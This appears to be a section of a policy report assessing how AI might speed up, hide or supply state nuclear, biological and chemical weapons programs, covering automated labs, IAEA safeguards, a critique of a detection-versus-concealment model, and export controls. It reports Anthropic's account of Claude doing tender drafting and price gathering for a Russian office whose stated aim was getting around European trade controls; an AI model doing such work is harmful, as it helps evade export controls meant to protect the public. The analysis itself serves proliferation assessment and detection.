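OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that "in much of life science, the bottleneck is iteration" and that autonomous laboratories can remove it. If that is right, AI could speed up many experiments as well as analysis. Suppose the 30-month biological program could do 9 of its 15 months of physical work in an automated laboratory, three times as fast. If its analysis were also three times as fast, the program would take 14 months, compared with 20 if only the analysis were faster.

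The GPT-5 results are good evidence that AI can improve a known process by trying many variations, but weaker evidence about what it could add to a weapons program. The protein glows, so a machine can easily measure each result. No program can run 200 outdoor trials a day, and each animal test takes just as long when many run at once. OpenAI and Ginkgo also compared their results with the best earlier ones, not with what human scientists could have achieved using the same equipment, so it is hard to separate GPT-5's contribution from that of the robots.

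The measured benefit of a self-driving lab depends on the strategy it is compared with. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (2026), a review of work in materials science, explains two common measures. The acceleration factor is how many times fewer experiments the lab needs to reach a goal than the comparison strategy, and the enhancement factor is how much better its results are after the same number of experiments. A tenfold gain over a strategy that picks experiments at random is a poor measure of uplift for a state's chemists, who would not pick them at random.

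Automated laboratories have also been limited to well-defined tasks with a single objective. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) attributes this to their inability to perceive what is happening in an experiment. It presents a more flexible laboratory that adjusts its procedures as it works, so this limit may not last.

Other obstacles look more durable. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that a wrong command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger people. A program that had spent years making its material would have good reason to check every command, and would lose some of the time that automation saved. Bajema and Zarka found that safety requirements and the variability of living things limit automation in biology. Automated chemistry lags further behind because reaction conditions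 are complex and hazardous. They also expect automation to require new practical skills rather than eliminate the old ones.

### Can simulation replace tests?

A program could also save time by simulating a test instead of carrying it out. Allison and Herzog argue that computers can increasingly do design checks that once required extensive human work or full-scale tests. Bajema and Zarka agree that AI is very good at modeling and trying design variations, but they warn that physical tests often reveal flaws the models did not predict. Small errors matter a great deal in nuclear processes, and living systems behave unpredictably.

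Whether a simulation can replace a test depends largely on the measurements available to check it. A country with decades of test records can compare its model's predictions with past results. A new program has a greater need for simulations but few records to check them against, so it has less reason to trust them. Better AI does not remove this problem, because a more sophisticated model trained on the same sparse data can still make errors that nobody notices until the test.

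A government that needs to be nearly sure its weapon works will probably insist on physical tests, while one that mainly wants its rivals to believe it has a weapon may accept a simulation. AI could therefore shorten a program if leaders skip a test because of its simulation, even if the simulation is inaccurate. An evaluator should count the time saved and estimate how much skipping the test lowers the chance that the weapon works.

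Simulation can reduce the number of tests a weapons program needs, but the program still needs a final test. If simulation rules out three of five candidate designs, the program has to test only two. This helps as long as the simulation has not ruled out the only design that would have worked.

### Do materials make nuclear uplift small?

Many nuclear experts think AI can add little because lack of knowledge is not what holds people back. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), based on expert workshops held in 2025, calls access to high-quality nuclear material the "principal bottleneck" for malicious actors. VCDNP, a Vienna research center that helped run the workshops, says the same about non-state groups (2025).

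This evidence does not apply directly to governments, because the workshops dealt with theft and sabotage at civilian nuclear facilities. A group that fails to steal material may have no other way to get it, but a government can build its own plants, though this takes years and a great deal of money. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that strengthening security at nuclear facilities may be more useful than focusing on AI capabilities. This is sensible advice for preventing theft, but stronger security would not stop a government that owns the facility.

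Bajema and Zarka make a similar argument about states, concluding that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear weapons program. The Manhattan Project's heavy spending on plants supports their conclusion about cost. The formula suggests that AI would not significantly reduce the time needed either, at least for a state that has yet to build its plants.

The main reply is that AI can loosen material limits. A 2023 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted that companies already use AI to detect faults in machines, and argued that the same methods could work in nuclear material production where operators have the necessary data. Specialists whom Bajema and Zarka surveyed thought AI might help optimize and troubleshoot enrichment, but saw the lack of data and the complexity of the process as constraints.

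Better process control can recover lost output, but it can't increase a plant's capacity. If faults keep a plant at 75 percent of capacity, eliminating all of them would raise output by a third. In the invented program, that would cut production from 18 months to 13.5. A serious breakdown, like the one at South Africa's enrichment plant, can cause a delay far longer than the 4.5 months saved. But an AI system learns to predict faults from operating records, which a new plant doesn't have, so states whose plants have been running for years would gain most from this kind of help.

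New manufacturing methods might shorten construction too. Allison and Herzog think that AI combined with 3D printing could help states make parts for fissile material production. The specialists in Bajema and Zarka's survey expected smaller gains, mostly for non-nuclear components, and doubted that the methods would work for the most specialized components. Even Allison and Herzog accept that "material throughput and physics impose hard stops", so they cap technological progress in their model.

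Present evidence favors the skeptics when a state has to build everything from scratch. Their argument is much weaker when the state has working plants, and weaker still when it already has the material.

### What this means for thresholds

Suppose three governments use the same AI system, which makes analysis three times as fast. One has no plant, as in the original 60-month program. Another has a working plant but no material, and a third already has enough material for a weapon. Without AI, each needs 24 months to design the weapon, with 15 for analysis and 9 for experiments. Assembly and testing still take 6 months, including 3 of analysis.

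| What the state already has | Months without AI | Months with AI | Months saved | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plant or material | 60 | 50 | 10 | 1.2 times |
| A plant but no material | 30 | 22 | 8 | 1.36 times |
| Enough material | 30 | 18 | 12 | 1.67 times |

AI cuts the design time from 24 months to 14. The state with only a plant benefits from only part of this reduction, because producing its material still takes 18 months. The formula alone would have predicted a finish in 18 months instead of 22, because it does not account for another task becoming the slowest.

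A stockpile would save the state with a plant 4 months if it used AI, but no time otherwise, because design without AI takes longer than production. Faster design therefore makes existing material more valuable to a weapons program and an accurate count of that material more important to everyone else.

The uneven effect matters in practice because several countries would not start from nothing. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced countries that know how to carry out every stage of making nuclear fuel but have not built a weapon. All are members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from having nuclear weapons. Having this knowledge does not mean having a plant or a stockpile, so these countries would start from different points. A developer that considered only states with no plant would underestimate what its model could do for some of these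 countries.

A threshold for nuclear uplift should therefore specify what the state is assumed to have already. If the threshold is a 1.5-fold speed-up of the whole program, a model that makes analysis three times as fast would fall short of it for a state with no fissile material, but exceed it for a state with enough for a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies struggle to assess nuclear risks because much of the relevant information is secret. Secrecy makes it hard to estimate how long each task takes, but a developer can state its assumed starting point and repeat its estimate for a state that already has material without using classified information.

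## Does AI help a state hide a program more than it helps others find it?

Outsiders know how much fissile material most states have because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounting, called nuclear safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. AI could weaken that check by letting a program use fewer people, less time or fewer tests, which would give outsiders fewer chances to notice it. But AI could also help inspectors and intelligence analysts search far more evidence than they can now.

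Published evidence covers only the use of AI to find weapons programs. Nobody has publicly documented a program that stayed hidden because of AI, but that is weak reassurance, because a successfully hidden program would not appear in the public record.

### How outsiders find a nuclear program

At sites a government has declared, inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements and leave seals and cameras to monitor the sites between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the IAEA's totals for 2025: nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals.

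Finding an undeclared site takes other evidence. Inspectors collect environmental samples, which laboratories test for traces of nuclear material that should not be there. Analysts study scientific publications, trade records and commercial satellite images, of which the IAEA acquired more than 2,800 in 2025. Governments that have spy satellites and intercept communications often share what they learn with the agency. These methods cover gaps in one another. For example, a satellite image can show a new building but not always its purpose, and if inspectors get in, a sample can reveal what happened there.

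Inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared sites, and outsiders did not discover how extensive its secret nuclear program was until 1991. Allison and Herzog write that the inspection system had largely missed the program because the system was poorly equipped to find undeclared sites or purchases from abroad. Inspectors faced a similar problem in North Korea in the early 1990s, when they struggled to establish whether its declarations were complete.

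Governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA broader inspection rights in states that accept it. By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with nuclear safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Inspectors have narrower rights in the other 47 states, and better software does not expand those rights.

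The IAEA also plans its work around how quickly a state could obtain material for a weapon. For each state, it identifies the possible routes, estimates how long each would take, and sorts them into near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) and long term. It checks shorter routes, and those that involve more sensitive material, more often and more intensively. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the agency define a "model undeclared nuclear facility" with standard processing times, so that estimates for different states would be consistent.

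If AI shortened a route from three years to eighteen months, this method would require more inspection, but the agency would first have to notice the change. It periodically reassesses what each state can do, and if it didn't account for AI, it could leave a route in the wrong category.

### Why biological programs are harder to verify

The treaty that bans biological weapons set up no inspectorate, so biology has no equivalent of the IAEA, which inspects nuclear material. Creating one would be difficult even if governments agreed to it. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and check the total against a state's records, but a biological program can grow what it needs from a small starting culture, so a matching inventory would prove little. The equipment is common in ordinary industry, and research on defending against a disease can look much like research on spreading it, so even full access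 to a laboratory might not reveal its purpose.

Outsiders missed the scale of the Soviet biological program and suspected Libya of one that did not exist. Biological programs are already hard to detect, which limits how much AI can add to their concealment. If outsiders had a 20 percent chance of discovering a biological program without AI, AI could lower that chance by at most 20 percentage points. If they had an 80 percent chance of discovering a nuclear program, AI could lower it by up to 80 points. AI could in principle improve detection more in biology than in the nuclear field, because detection starts from a lower level, but detectors would need data that no inspectorate is collecting.

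### A model of the race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog have published the most explicit attempt to compare how much AI helps a state hide a weapons program with how much it helps others find it, though only for nuclear programs. They use one index for the proliferator's ability to avoid detection, which starts at 20, and another for everyone else's ability to detect the program, which starts at 50.

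The proliferator's index follows an S-shaped curve that rises quickly at first and levels off at 120, to represent physical limits. After t years it is:

P = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here g is the growth rate. Without a ceiling, the index would double every three years in the slow scenario (g = 0.23), about every two years in the medium scenario (g = 0.33), and every seven months in the fast scenario (g = 1.19).

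Allison and Herzog argue that detection has improved in bursts after crises. The Cold War prompted the first US spy satellites, and Iraq prompted the Additional Protocol. The detector's index in the model therefore rises in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and another 4 in year 7.

Subtracting the detector's index from the proliferator's gives the gap, which sets the probability of detection:

Detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

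The 0.1 is a floor. However far ahead the proliferator gets, there is still a 10 percent chance that something gives the program away.

| Who is ahead | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| Detector by 30 points (the starting position) | Almost 100% |
| Detector by 10 | 98% |
| Detector by 5 | 89% |
| Neither | 55% |
| Proliferator by 5 | 21% |
| Proliferator by 10 | 12% |
| Proliferator by 30 | 10% |

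The model's last assumption is that a state somewhere in the world attempts a secret program once every 20 years on average, or 0.05 times a year. Multiplying that rate by the chance of escaping detection and adding up the results over ten years gives the expected number of undetected attempts.

Allison and Herzog then test a much larger investment in detection, which adds 12 points in year 1 and 10 points in each of years 3 and 6, and makes detection respond more sharply to the gap. The table shows their results and the time at which the proliferator overtakes the detector, calculated from the formulas.

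| Growth of the proliferator's index | Overtakes in year | Undetected attempts in ten years | Overtakes in year, with large upgrades | Undetected attempts, with large upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6.3 | 0.17 | 10.3 | About 0 |
| Medium | 4.4 | 0.26 | 7.2 | 0.13 |
| Fast | 1.1 | 0.40 | 1.4 | 0.39 |

An expected 0.40 attempts means a 33 percent chance of at least one undetected program in the decade, and 0.17 means a 16 percent chance. So large, early upgrades almost eliminate this risk if AI helps proliferators slowly, halve it at medium speed, and hardly change it at high speed.

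Another version assumes that more governments are tempted to try once the proliferator is far ahead, so the rate of attempts can rise to four times its normal level. The result doesn't change in the slow scenario, but it rises from 0.26 to 0.36 in the medium scenario and from 0.40 to 1.44 in the fast one, or to 0.90 with the large upgrades. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI advances this quickly, governments would gain more from controlling the technology and reducing states' reasons to want nuclear weapons than from better detectors.

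### What drives the model's results

Detection falls from 98 to 12 percent as the gap moves by only 20 points, so nearly every attempt fails before the proliferator overtakes and about 90 percent succeed afterwards. This makes the results easy to check by hand. Once the proliferator is ahead, undetected attempts accumulate at about 0.045 a year (0.05 × 0.9). In the slow scenario, it is ahead for the last 3.7 years, which gives about 0.17 undetected attempts (3.7 × 0.045). The same approximation reproduces the other five results to within 0.01.

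The fast scenario's total of 0.40 is close to the maximum the assumptions allow. With 0.05 attempts a year for ten years and at least a 10 percent chance of detecting each one, the total cannot exceed 0.45 however powerful AI becomes. Even an AI that put proliferators ahead on the first day would add only 0.05 to the fast scenario. The version with opportunism has a limit of 1.8. These figures can't be used to estimate how bad very rapid progress would be, because the assumed number of attempts largely determines the answer.

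Allison and Herzog defend the rate of 0.05 in three ways. They say it reproduces the IAEA's assessment that the probability of detection is about 90 percent, although in their model the rate of attempts does not affect detection. They also assume that each of the ten or so countries that have mastered making nuclear fuel but have no weapon has a 0.5 percent chance per year of starting a secret program. Finally, they count four clandestine efforts that came to light between 1991 and 2024, two of which began before 1991. Leaving out those two gives a rate of 0.06. But this count includes only discovered programs. Any that stayed hidden would raise the rate, and the model is meant to estimate those hidden programs.

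The near-zero result for slow growth depends on ending the simulation after ten years. Allison and Herzog describe the detector's lead as permanent in this case, but by their formula the proliferator overtakes the detector after 10.3 years. In the long run the proliferator wins every scenario, since its ceiling is 120 and the detector never gets past 82. That may turn out to be right, but it is an assumption built into the model.

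In the fast scenario, the large upgrades delay the crossover by only about four months, and detection is close to its 10 percent floor for most of the decade with or without them. When states respond to opportunity, the upgrades still cut undetected attempts from 1.44 to 0.90. Almost all of that reduction comes from fewer governments trying, because the upgrades keep the gap near 40 points, where the model assumes governments become tempted to try. Nobody has evidence for that threshold, and Allison and Herzog say they chose these parameters for plausibility, without precedents to go on.

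The paper also contains some errors:

- One of its two formulas for detection has the wrong sign, so that detection improves as proliferators get better at hiding. The formula given above is the other one, and it matches the published results.
- Allison and Herzog say they chose the steepness of the curve to match the IAEA's aim of detecting about 90 percent of significant diversions of material. At the starting gap of 30 points, the formula gives almost 100 percent. It gives 90 percent only when the detector's lead has shrunk to about 5 points.
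- They write that raising the floor on detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the danger in the fastest scenarios. By the formula, the share of attempts that escape would fall from 90 to 85 percent, a cut of about 6 percent. A test in their own appendix agrees with the smaller figure.

The last error affects their advice, because they recommend raising the floor, for example with wider environmental sampling, as one of the two most effective steps. Raising it a lot would help, since the floor sets a limit on everything else, but a five-point increase would do little by itself.

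The choice of what to model raises deeper problems. The proliferator's index is supposed to measure the ability to avoid detection, but its growth rates come from 3D printing, computer chips and general AI capabilities. An AI system's doubled score on mathematics problems does not mean that a state can hide an enrichment plant twice as well. The model also gives outsiders only one chance to discover each attempt, determined by the gap at that moment. Real programs last for years, so outsiders who miss one early may still find it later.

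The model also leaves out how governments react when their programs are found. The political scientist Vipin Narang distinguishes "hiding", in which a state pursues weapons in secret, from "sprinting", in which it races for them openly. Allison and Herzog use this distinction to note that a sudden improvement in detection might make a hiding state give up or pause, but might also make it sprint. Even if better detection reduced the number of secret programs, it could therefore speed up an existing one.

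The model still helps organize thinking. It shows that an upgrade can postpone the crossover only if it arrives before proliferators pull ahead. In the fast scenario, doubling the size of the year 3 upgrade would not postpone the crossover, because the upgrade would come almost two years too late. Outsiders can observe whether detectors actually improve this slowly.

### What inspectors do with AI now

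Reviewing video is the most advanced use. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the IAEA authorized image analysis based on deep learning (a method in which software learns patterns from many examples) at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency reports a "substantial reduction" in the time inspectors spend on review but gives no figure.

*How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the European Union's Joint Research Centre, describes a tool that the centre's scientists developed with EU inspectors. The inspectors trained it to pick out periods when something relevant may have happened. It reduced the number of events that people had to review closely over six months from 700 to 11.

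That is a large saving of labor, but it is not a measure of detection. The Joint Research Centre asserts that the tool still spots everything that matters, without publishing how many staged or real events it tested or how many the tool missed. Even a perfect score would leave doubt if the test was small. If inspectors staged 100 suspicious events and the tool caught them all, the true miss rate could still be about 3 percent. With 30 events, it could be about 10 percent. (Both figures are upper limits at 95 percent confidence.)

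Results from outside the nuclear field give a reason to ask for such tests. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) examined off-the-shelf methods for spotting unusual events in ordinary surveillance video. When set to catch 90 percent of the abnormal frames, the methods produced a median of about 32,000 false alarms an hour. An hour of video at ten frames a second has 36,000 frames, so the software wrongly flagged almost nine out of ten. A method trained on one collection of videos and tested on another did no better than chance.

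Inspectors' tools should do much better than this because they look for a few known kinds of activity in places where little happens, and inspectors train and check them on their own footage. But the results suggest that a tool that works at one plant may fail at the next, which would justify approving tools separately for each facility, as the IAEA appears to be doing. Separate approval would also make adoption slow, much as Allison and Herzog assume.

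Video review mainly protects declared sites. For undeclared ones, the evidence on AI is thinner:

- The organization preparing for the treaty that bans all nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, Allison and Herzog report. It combines shock waves in the ground, sound in the air and sea, and radioactive traces. Its aim is to detect at least 90 percent of one-kiloton explosions, but that is a target for the whole network, and it does not show how much AI contributes. A nuclear test also comes late in a program, if it comes at all.
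- Researchers have had early promise with AI that reads heat images from satellites. Allison and Herzog caution that finding sites automatically remains difficult, partly because states deliberately disguise them. In January 2025, experts at a workshop summarized in the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* advised the agency to develop its own benchmarks for satellite analysis, to find out how well models perform under its working conditions.
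- The IAEA uses machine learning to collect open-source information and to help analysts decide what to read first. It has also introduced a chatbot that runs on its own computers, mainly for administrative work.

None of these uses has a published estimate of how many more hidden programs it would help find. The IAEA reports that its cameras, electronic seals and monitors were available more than 99.9 percent of the time. That is impressive, especially since some of them are in Ukraine, but a camera at a declared plant would not show a secret plant operating elsewhere.

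The workshop's experts concluded that AI cannot replace the agency's analysts and inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state. They said that today's generative AI unavoidably produces some convincing but false answers, and warned that fake images and documents can spread disinformation on a new scale. Because the agency relies on open sources, AI could give it more false leads as well as help it sort through them. According to Citizen Portal, a site that summarizes public meetings, the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, denied that it follows "some mysterious AI platform". He said that AI filters and orders information, while people inspect and draw the conclusions.

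### More alarms, more unexplained findings

Hidden weapons programs are so rare that even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose analysts use AI to screen 10,000 industrial sites, one of which belongs to a secret program. The AI has a 90 percent chance of flagging that site and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent sites. It will flag about 100 innocent sites, so the chance that any one flagged site is the real one is less than 1 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise that chance to about 8 percent. Raising the detection rate to 100 percent, with the false alarm rate still at 1 percent, would leave it at about 1 percent.

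Investigating the sites that AI flags takes analysts, diplomacy, inspections and laboratory time. The IAEA collected nearly 1,000 samples of all kinds in 2025, and its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists more laboratory capacity for environmental samples among its funding priorities, alongside AI. If laboratory capacity is the limit, software that flags twice as many sites will mostly lengthen the queue for analysis.

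A real finding can also go unexplained for years. Inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran, visited in 2019 and 2020. The IAEA's Director General later told its Board that the agency had been seeking explanations from Iran ever since, including at many high-level meetings. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) recounts that the Board asked for a full assessment of possible undeclared material in November 2024. The sampling had worked, but the agency lacked a credible account of where the particles came from. An AI system can suggest explanations, but it cannot make a government confirm one.

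Without access, inspectors can lose track even of material they once measured. Iran suspended cooperation after the June 2025 strikes, and in January 2026 the IAEA told Iran that without declarations and access it would be unable to conclude that no declared material had been diverted. The Washington Examiner's *IAEA’s inability to enter Iran blocks oversight of nuclear program* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it had been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium for nearly a year. Iran argued that normal inspections were no longer feasible. Satellite images could still show activity around the sites, but could not measure what was inside.

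For now, AI saves inspectors time at places they can already see. It has not been shown to help them much in finding a secret program, which would be somewhere they can't see.

### Measuring concealment

The quantity to measure is how much AI changes the probability that others detect a program, or how early they detect it. Early detection is more useful because it leaves time to respond.

Part of AI's effect on the chance of discovery comes from speed. Suppose outsiders have a 20 percent chance of discovering a program in each year that it runs. Over five years, the chance is 67 percent (1 − 0.8^5). If AI shortens the program to four years, the chance falls to 59 percent, even though the program is no better hidden in any given year. If detectors' own AI raises the annual chance to 30 percent, the chance over four years is 76 percent, which is higher than before either side had AI. An evaluator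 should report the annual chance separately from the total, so that readers don't mistake a faster program for a better hidden one.

Real programs are too few and too secret for researchers to estimate these probabilities from them. A practical alternative is to have analysts search for simulated programs. Researchers would invent a country and produce the evidence that outsiders might have about it, such as satellite images, sample results and publications. Some versions of the country would contain a weapons program and others only civilian industry. The IAEA's model of an undeclared facility could be a starting point, because experts from many countries have already agreed on how fast such a facility would work.

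The study would need to test four combinations, because the state and the analysts could each work with or without AI. This table gives invented results for the share of programs that analysts find within a fixed time.

| | Analysts without AI | Analysts with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Program without AI | 60% | 75% |
| Program with AI | 45% | 65% |

In this example, a program's use of AI lowers the share of programs that analysts find by 15 percentage points if the analysts have no AI and by 10 if they do. When both sides use AI, analysts find 65 percent of programs, compared with 60 percent when neither does. A developer who tested only the program's side would report that AI makes programs easier to hide, while a company selling tools to inspectors could use the same study to report that AI makes them easier to find. Both would be correct, but a government couldn't tell from either figure what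 to expect, because that depends on which side adopts AI first. The comparison should therefore be repeated as inspectors' tools change.

The researchers would also have to count how often analysts accuse a country that has no program. Otherwise, analysts could score 100 percent by accusing every country. The researchers would also need many trials. With 100 trials per cell, a measured difference of 15 points would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take roughly 700 trials per cell, though giving every group of analysts the same set of countries could reduce that number.

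Simulated evidence is limited to the clues its designers think of. Before 1991, few designers would have imagined a program like Iraq's, so they might well have used declared plants in a test of this kind and given the inspection system a good score. Researchers could reduce this problem by including disguised historical cases and having different teams design the simulated countries. The results would reveal which programs analysts miss, so a government laboratory or the IAEA would have to run the study and publish only the overall rates.

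## Can AI help a state obtain controlled goods?

Even a well-hidden weapons program may have to buy equipment from foreign companies, and its purchases leave records with sellers, banks and customs services. AI can help the program's purchasing staff do their paperwork faster, but it can also help outsiders search those records.

### Why programs buy abroad, and what governments control

Few countries make every machine, material and instrument that a weapons program needs, so a state that knows what to buy must still find a way to get it. According to openDemocracy, Iranian officials paid A.Q. Khan's network around $3 million for centrifuge designs in 1987, but Iran then struggled to buy the parts. In 1993 it agreed to a larger deal with the network for machines and parts. An AI system that supplied equally good designs would still have left Iran struggling to buy the parts.

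Export controls are national rules that require sellers to get a government license before they send certain goods, software or technology abroad, or that forbid sales to certain buyers. Supplier countries coordinate their lists of controlled items through bodies such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. After the Khan network came to light, the United Nations required its members to introduce national controls, according to Norway's defense research institute (FFI, 2007). The US Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

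Many controlled goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Whether a valve needs a license can depend on its exact specifications, which customs records rarely include. According to WCO News, the magazine of the World Customs Organization, customs codes also don't match the control lists. A single code can cover goods from several control categories, and the same controlled product can be shipped under many codes.

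The number of shipments makes this harder. A Bureau of Industry and Security official said the United States had more than 32 million dual-use exports in 2021, and that the bureau had about 150 enforcement agents and 40 analysts to find the illegal ones. That is about 800,000 exports per analyst. In fiscal year 2025 the bureau completed 1,840 end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are being used as promised. All but 54 took place after the goods shipped.

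### The Khan network

Khan built a purchasing network for Pakistan's enrichment program and later used it to sell nuclear technology for profit. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), from the London defense think tank RUSI, describes what his customers received. Iran got centrifuge drawings and samples in the late 1980s, and North Korea got around two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment in about 2000. Libya ordered a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges and received uranium in gas form and a weapon design. The network had to buy or make roughly a million parts for the Libyan plant, or about 100 per centrifuge.

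Western intelligence agencies had been following Khan and had informants in his network. On 4 October 2003, a ship bound for Libya made an unscheduled stop at the Italian port of Taranto, where US and Italian authorities removed five containers holding thousands of centrifuge components. The seizure gave the United States and Britain proof they could use in negotiations without revealing their informants. Libya, which had never managed to use what it bought, renounced its weapons programs that December. Khan confessed on television early the next year.

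AI could have handled much of the correspondence needed to order a million parts. It could also have reduced the number of people who knew about the orders and might have become informants. But Libya was paying for access to Khan's suppliers and for what Pakistan had learned about centrifuges, and faster correspondence would not have provided either.

The Khan case is a weak baseline for measuring what AI would change. In 2005 the Carnegie Endowment stressed how much about Khan's activities remained unknown, and even the price Khan charged Libya is uncertain. RUSI repeats a story from former CIA director George Tenet that the agency believed the price was $100 million, while the Libyans thought it was $200 million.

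### A Russian purchasing office that used Claude

Iran and North Korea also bought a great deal abroad themselves, and an AI system fits most easily into this kind of in-house purchasing. In September 2026 Anthropic described a Russia-based user who bought goods with civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defense customers. The user claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau and, in briefings for a director, openly described the purpose of the purchases as getting around European trade controls.

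Claude did the office's clerical work. It worked with software that operates a web browser to collect prices and links for roughly 40 line items per tender (a formal invitation to suppliers to bid). It also merged spreadsheets, updated the office's project management tools, and drafted tender documents and requests for quotes in English, Chinese and Russian. Anthropic considers this a complete automation of work that a procurement clerk would otherwise have done.

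This account comes from Anthropic, Claude's developer, and concerns conventional military supply, not nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. One of the contracts was for building a hospital. For some orders, Anthropic could not confirm that the final customer had any link to the Russian government or defense industry. Anthropic also did not estimate how many hours Claude saved or establish that customers received anything they could not have obtained without it. The case is good evidence that purchasing staff find AI useful, but it provides little evidence about whether AI gets controlled goods to a buyer who would otherwise have failed to obtain them.

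### Paperwork is only part of a purchase

AI lets each clerk handle more inquiries, work in more languages and finish documents sooner. Suppose a clerk needs 15 minutes to find a price for one item, so that a tender with 40 items takes 10 hours. If AI finds the prices and the clerk spends 3 minutes checking each one, the tender takes 2 hours. (These times are invented.)

The buyer still needs a license or a seller willing to sell without one, a bank that will process the payment, and a carrier that will deliver the goods. Some paperwork also has to go through a person. *Diaz Trade Law's Even AI Needs A License (2026)* reports a January 2026 US customs ruling that only a licensed broker may complete and submit a certain form for a new importer.

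Faster paperwork saves a lawful buyer little time. If an order takes 8 days of paperwork, 62 days of license review, and 30 days of manufacture and shipping, cutting the paperwork to 2 days shortens the wait from 100 days to 94.

A secret program differs because most sellers should refuse it, so making more inquiries might matter more than making them faster. Suppose each inquiry has a 2 percent chance of reaching a careless seller and a 1 percent chance of reaching someone who alerts the authorities. If AI raises the number of inquiries from 20 to 100, the chance of finding at least one careless seller rises from 33 to 87 percent, and the chance that someone alerts the authorities rises from 18 to 63 percent.

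This calculation treats each seller's answer as independent, which overstates the buyer's chances. If only three companies make an item and all three check their customers carefully, a hundred inquiries will achieve no more than three. AI should therefore help most with ordinary equipment that many companies sell, and least with the specialized items that delay a program.

### AI on the other side

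Governments have plenty of room to improve how they detect illegal exports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (May 2026) found that specialists looking for illegal exports to Russia and Belarus had relied heavily on manual searches and spreadsheets to go through millions of shipping records. One specialist looked for transactions 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. The audit covers fiscal years 2022 and 2023, so the bureau may have better tools now. Banks are in a similar position. *The Conquest of Military Dual-Use Goods Detection in Trade Finance* (McKinney and Stoltenberg, 2025) describes their compliance checks as consisting mainly of older screening technology.

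The most informative test of machine learning on weapons-related trade comes from *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021), which reports on a two-year project by two nonprofits, C4ADS and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, using commercially available shipping records. Analysts found that checking shipments against lists of controlled products did little to help find new suspicious buyers, because product categories are so broad. They had more success when they looked at who traded with whom. They started with 55 organizations in Pakistan that governments had already linked to the country's nuclear program, then identified their foreign suppliers and those suppliers' other Pakistani customers. The US government later added at least six of the companies they had singled out to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organizations on it.

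That work took a lot of labor, so the project tried two kinds of machine learning:

- One model looked for shipments by organizations already on a list, whose names often appear in records with different spellings. It found up to twice as many of their shipments as ordinary screening and saved 200 hours of data processing. In one weekly batch of 6,179 shipments it flagged 46, which analysts reviewed in about an hour. Two were false alarms.
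- Another model learned to compress and reconstruct records of ordinary trade, and flagged those it reconstructed badly because they were unusual. From 4.3 million records it produced 50 leads. The US government later acted against four of those companies.

Four out of 50 is 8 percent, but the true success rate could be higher, because a government may have reasons not to act against a company it suspects. The government may also have found the four without the model's help. Nobody knows how many suspicious companies the model missed. But one of the model's leads was a company that the earlier method could not have found, because the company had no recorded trade with any known organization. The US government later acted against two of that company's suppliers.

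More recent figures come from outside weapons control. iAfrica's *Morocco’s Customs AI Audits $65m in Imports, Recovers $5m in Undervaluation* cites unnamed sources who say AI and other digital tools helped Moroccan customs recover about $5 million from importers who had understated the value of their goods. In December 2025 the US Treasury's financial crime agency announced that it had used new data techniques on more than a million reports of cash transactions and 87,000 reports of suspicious activity. Crowell & Moring's *The Month In International Trade* (2026) lists the results as six notices of investigation, dozens of referrals to the tax authorities and 50 warning letters to money services businesses. Neither agency compared its results with what its staff would have found using older methods, so the figures don't measure uplift.

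Other projects have no reported results yet. US customs hired Exiger in 2025 to help detect goods sent through third countries to avoid tariffs and sanctions, as Jamison (2025) reported in *Exiger Secures CBP Contract to Enhance Illicit Transshipment Detection*. A wider plan for an AI-powered "detective border", which targets tariff evasion rather than weapons, was still in development when Curtis described it in *Trump admin deploys AI to crack down on China-linked tariff dodging*.

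All these tools depend on honest data and on experts to review what they flag. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) warns that governments may manipulate official trade statistics to conceal sanctioned trade. *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (2025) searched for suspicious shipments of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and it cautions that its statistical risk scores do not confirm that anyone broke the law.

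Export control agencies could test AI fairly easily, because they already choose which buyers to visit. Of the 676 end-use checks in the US audit, 38 (about 6 percent) found signs of a violation, and officials could not complete another 94. An agency could let AI choose half of its checks and specialists the other half, then compare how many violations each half uncovered. With 338 checks in each half, the agency could probably detect a doubling of the violation rate from 6 to 12 percent.

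### Three quantities to measure

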